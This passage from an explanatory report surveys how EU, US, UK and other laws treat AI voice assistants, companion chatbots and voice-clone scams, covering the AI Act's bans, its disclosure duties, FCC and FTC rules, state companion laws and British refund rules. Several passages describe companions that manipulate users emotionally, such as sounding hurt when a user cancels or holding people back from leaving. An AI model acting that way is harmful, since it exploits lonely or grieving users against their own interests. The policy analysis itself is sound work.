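The bans apply to fraudsters too. The AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the European Commission does not consider crime a personal purpose. The Commission lists a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice as an example of a deceptive technique. According to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), AI systems intended for scams may fall under the bans if they cause significant financial harm. The Commission plans to watch how member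 states interpret that phrase, so it isn't yet clear how much a victim must lose for the bans to apply.

A system that occasionally makes things up by mistake may not count as deceptive if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. The Commission limits this to systems that are not meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health, where errors are likely to do serious harm. A general assistant that misjudged two prescriptions might qualify, but one sold as a health adviser probably would not.

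A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. The think tank says the bans became enforceable in August 2025, but the European Commission writes that the enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the Act's provisions on fines took effect a year before those on market surveillance, the process by which authorities investigate products.

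Which regulator investigates an assistant depends on who made its underlying model. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an assistant when the same corporate group built both the assistant and its general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a large AI company's own voice assistant, while a national regulator would usually supervise a small companion app built on another company's model.

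The same law added a rule that AI systems may not generate realistic images, video or audio, including synthetic voices, of an identifiable person engaged in sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

### What a European listener must be told

Article 50 of the AI Act requires openness about AI without restricting its uses, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* points out. Article 50 imposes four duties, and all of them can apply to a voice assistant at once.

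| Subject | Who must comply | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking with an AI | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Synthetic audio | Provider | Mark the audio so that software can detect that it is artificial | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Emotion recognition | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it that it is operating | 2 August 2026 |
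| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |

The Digital Omnibus delayed only the duty to mark synthetic content, and only for systems on the market before August, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. That delay ended on 2 December, so all four duties now apply in full. Breaking them can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

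The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list voice assistants and AI companions among the systems covered by the first transparency duty, which is to inform people that they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. If a product is open to the general public, this must also be clear to children, older people and people with disabilities. An assistant that phones others on someone's behalf should disclose that it is artificial and whom it represents. By that standard, a greeting from a "virtual support agent" seems too vague.

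An honest bank's assistant must therefore introduce itself as an AI when it calls the retired teacher. The notice about emotion recognition is more useful to the widower, because he learns from it that the software analyzes how he sounds as well as what he says.

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes the sound of a voice. This covers software that detects fear in a caller's voice, but not software that reads the words "I'm frightened" in a transcript. The definition applies less clearly to a speech-to-speech model that answers a shaky voice more softly without ever labeling an emotion. A company could argue that such a product has no emotion recognition, even though the user would notice no difference from one that does.

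The Act classes emotion recognition systems as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, a company that runs an assistant like Sympatheia in Europe does not have to meet them, but it must tell users that the assistant reads their emotions.

Publishing an AI system under a free licence doesn't remove the Article 50 duties, but they don't apply to someone who publishes only a component, such as a model. A developer who turned Sympatheia's released model into an app would probably have to add the label and the watermark.

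The European Commission stresses that a system can meet all the Article 50 transparency duties and still break the ban on manipulation. A company therefore can't defend a harmful sales technique in its companion app by pointing out that the app introduced itself as an AI.

### American rules for calls and companions

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Federal agencies apply older rules on robocalls and fraud to synthetic voices, and states have started to regulate companion chatbots. The table covers two federal rules, one federal inquiry and two state laws.

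| Measure | Who must comply | What they must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices (February 2024) | Anyone who places calls with an AI-generated voice | Get the person's consent first, with some exceptions, and identify who is responsible for the call | $500 per violation in a private lawsuit, up to $1,500 if deliberate; the FCC can also fine callers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) impersonation rule (April 2024) | Anyone who poses as a business or government agency in trade | Stop doing so | Up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate, and refunds for victims |
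| FTC inquiry into companion chatbots (September 2025) | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Answer questions about their products | None for how the chatbots behave |
| California's Senate Bill 243 (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose the AI if people could mistake it for a human, follow a suicide-prevention protocol and protect minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
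| New York's AI companion law (November 2025) | Operators of AI companions | Tell users they are not talking to a human, and detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | Up to $15,000 a day, in a case brought by the attorney general |

The FCC's ruling interprets the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a 1991 law that restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The agency decided that an AI-generated voice is artificial even if it can hold a conversation. Without the ruling, a company might have argued that a caller like "Carolina" counts as a live agent. The ruling requires consent but does not require the caller to say that the voice is artificial.

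It has two large gaps. It applies to whoever places the call, so it doesn't cover schemes like ATHR, in which the victim dials the number, and it doesn't cover conversations inside an app. Its legal footing also weakened slightly in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that trial courts in private lawsuits don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge could decide that synthetic speech is not an "artificial voice" under that law, though that reading would be hard to defend.

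The FTC's impersonation rule fits the fake "care team" well, because the caller claims to represent a real bank. The rule applies whether the voice is human or synthetic, and whatever its tone. But as adopted in 2024, it covers only the impersonation of businesses and government agencies, so it doesn't apply to a clone of someone's sister's voice. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to hold companies liable for supplying tools that they know, or have reason to know, customers are using for impersonation. Such liability could have reached voice-cloning services.

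The FTC's inquiry concerns the widower's situation more than the teacher's. The agency asked the seven companies how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm, especially to children and teenagers. The companies have to answer, but the inquiry doesn't require them to change anything. Their answers could still be useful because outside researchers rarely see a company's own tests of what keeps people talking.

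### Companion laws in California and New York

Whether the state laws cover a voice assistant depends on how it behaves. California's law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and stand-alone smart speakers that do not sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that sets timers would be exempt, but it could lose its exemption after an update that made it remember and comfort its owner.

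New York's definition covers systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It mentions software that detects emotion in a voice. The operator must tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not talking to a human. The law requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours if the conversation continues. California requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows to be minors.

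Few people would hear the second notice. Even the heaviest users in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, and the widower would have to talk to his assistant for more than six times that long before it reminded him.

Both laws focus on suicide and on confusion about whether the user is talking to a human. A suicide protocol could save lives, but neither law forbids a companion from sounding hurt when someone cancels, or from holding people back with the "one more thing" message that worked so well in the goodbye experiment. Neither requires disclosure of commissions on the products a companion recommends.

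### Cases that involved a synthetic or supportive voice

The FCC fined Steve Kramer, who organised the New Hampshire robocall, for falsifying the caller ID. The fine is the best-known American penalty for a call with a synthetic voice, but it had little to do with the voice. Kramer had placed the calls before the agency ruled on AI voices.

In 2025, the Italian data protection authority fined Luka €5 million. Luka is the American company behind Replika, a "virtual friend" that people can write to or speak with. The authority found that Luka had no proper legal basis for processing users' data, had not explained the processing clearly and had no effective age checks. The authority did not decide whether Replika's emotional manner was manipulative.

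In January 2025, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing risks to young users, but published few details. In these cases, regulators relied on what they could prove from documents, such as a false phone number or a missing age check. Proving that a tone of voice overcame someone's judgement would be much harder.

### Making banks pay for scams

Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, including by phone. The Payment Systems Regulator's rules cover domestic bank transfers of up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the firm that received the money then covers half. The bank can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

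Suppose the retired teacher lives in Britain and sends £10,000 to the "safe" account. If her bank deducts the full £100, she gets £9,900 back, and her bank and the receiving firm each pay £4,950. Before these rules, many banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but some had not signed it, and the receiving firm seldom paid anything.

The change gives banks a financial reason to prevent fraud. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 500 unusual £10,000 transfers is a scam that a phone call from the bank would stop. For each call, the sending bank would save an average of

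£4,950 ÷ 500 = £9.90

If the call costs £5 in staff time, it pays for itself, whereas a bank that owed its customers nothing would simply lose the £5. The receiving firm gains a similar reason to close accounts that thieves use to collect money, which warning the victim cannot achieve.

British banks may also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. This weakens one of a soothing caller's main tools, which is pressing the victim to act before she speaks to anyone else. Holds can also delay honest customers' payments, such as house deposits or builders' bills.

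Under the refund rules, a bank can't deduct the £100 or refuse a claim because the customer was negligent if the customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. British regulators say bereavement can make someone vulnerable. The widower could therefore receive extra protection in Britain for much the same condition that the European Commission excludes from Article 5(1)(b).

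The negligence exception limits the risk, raised by critics of refunds, that customers will become careless if they expect to get their money back. Even with a possible refund, few people would want to go through five hours of terror. A more serious problem is that the rules don't cover international transfers or cash, and usually don't cover payments into the victim's own cryptocurrency account. The California mother who wired money to Mexico for her supposedly kidnapped daughter would have had no claim under rules like these. The widower would also have no claim if his assistant talked him into a genuine but terrible investment.

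The British rules also place the whole cost on payment firms, although phone networks carried the call and a voice company may have supplied the caller. Australia's broader Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in 2025, allows the government to impose duties on banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms, with fines of around A$50 million for serious failures. Singapore makes banks and telecoms companies compensate some phishing victims if the firms neglected specific duties, but its scheme centres on fake websites and excludes people who give their details away over the phone.

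### Technique, identity or harm

Lawmakers disagree about whether to restrict the emotional technique, the false identity or the resulting harm, and each choice protects different people.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the AI Act should recognise emotional manipulation and dependency as damage without requiring physical harm. The Commission's guidelines already cover psychological harm, but they aren't binding, and their main example of a harmful companion mentions suicidal behaviour. A clearer rule could let an authority act while a company is still training its assistant to sound hurt, before anyone has lost money or stopped seeing friends.

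The technique is hard to define because a good assistant can sound just as warm as a manipulative one. A rule against excessive warmth would restrict helplines and miss scammers who impersonate stern police officers. A much narrower rule would forbid secretly using someone's emotional state to time a sale. It would still allow assistants to comfort people, and investigators could use the company's records to check compliance.

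Rules about identity are easier to apply because investigators need to establish only whether the caller represents the bank, not what the victim felt. These rules suit impersonation scams, but they do little for someone who knows that his companion is an AI and trusts it anyway. They can also go too far. Some respondents to a consultation wanted the EU to ban voice clones in consumer apps altogether, which could have taken away a familiar voice from people who have lost their own. The European Commission concluded that the proposal did not meet the threshold for a ban.

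Rules about harm cover any technique, including future ones, and don't restrict harmless warmth. But they usually apply only after someone has been hurt. They work best when the loss is large and easy to count, such as £10,000 missing from an account, and badly when the harm is a year of slightly worse decisions or small purchases spread over a million people.

Criminals will ignore a duty to disclose that they are using an AI voice. Labels on legitimate calls could even help them if people came to assume that every unlabelled voice was human.

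Supporters of regulation can reply that criminals depend on companies that do obey the law. CallFlow buys its voice from a commercial service, its calls travel over phone networks, and the money passes through banks. In Europe, the provider of the voice must watermark the audio even if its customer is a criminal. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the New Hampshire robocalls, paid $1 million and agreed to verify caller IDs more strictly.

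Each of these companies can also overreact. A phone network that blocks too many calls may cut off a hospital, and a bank that fears having to give refunds may question every large payment an older customer makes. Fraudsters can avoid the voice provider by running an open model on their own computer. They still need somewhere to send the money, and a British bank's duty to refund the victim is the same whether the caller was software or a person.
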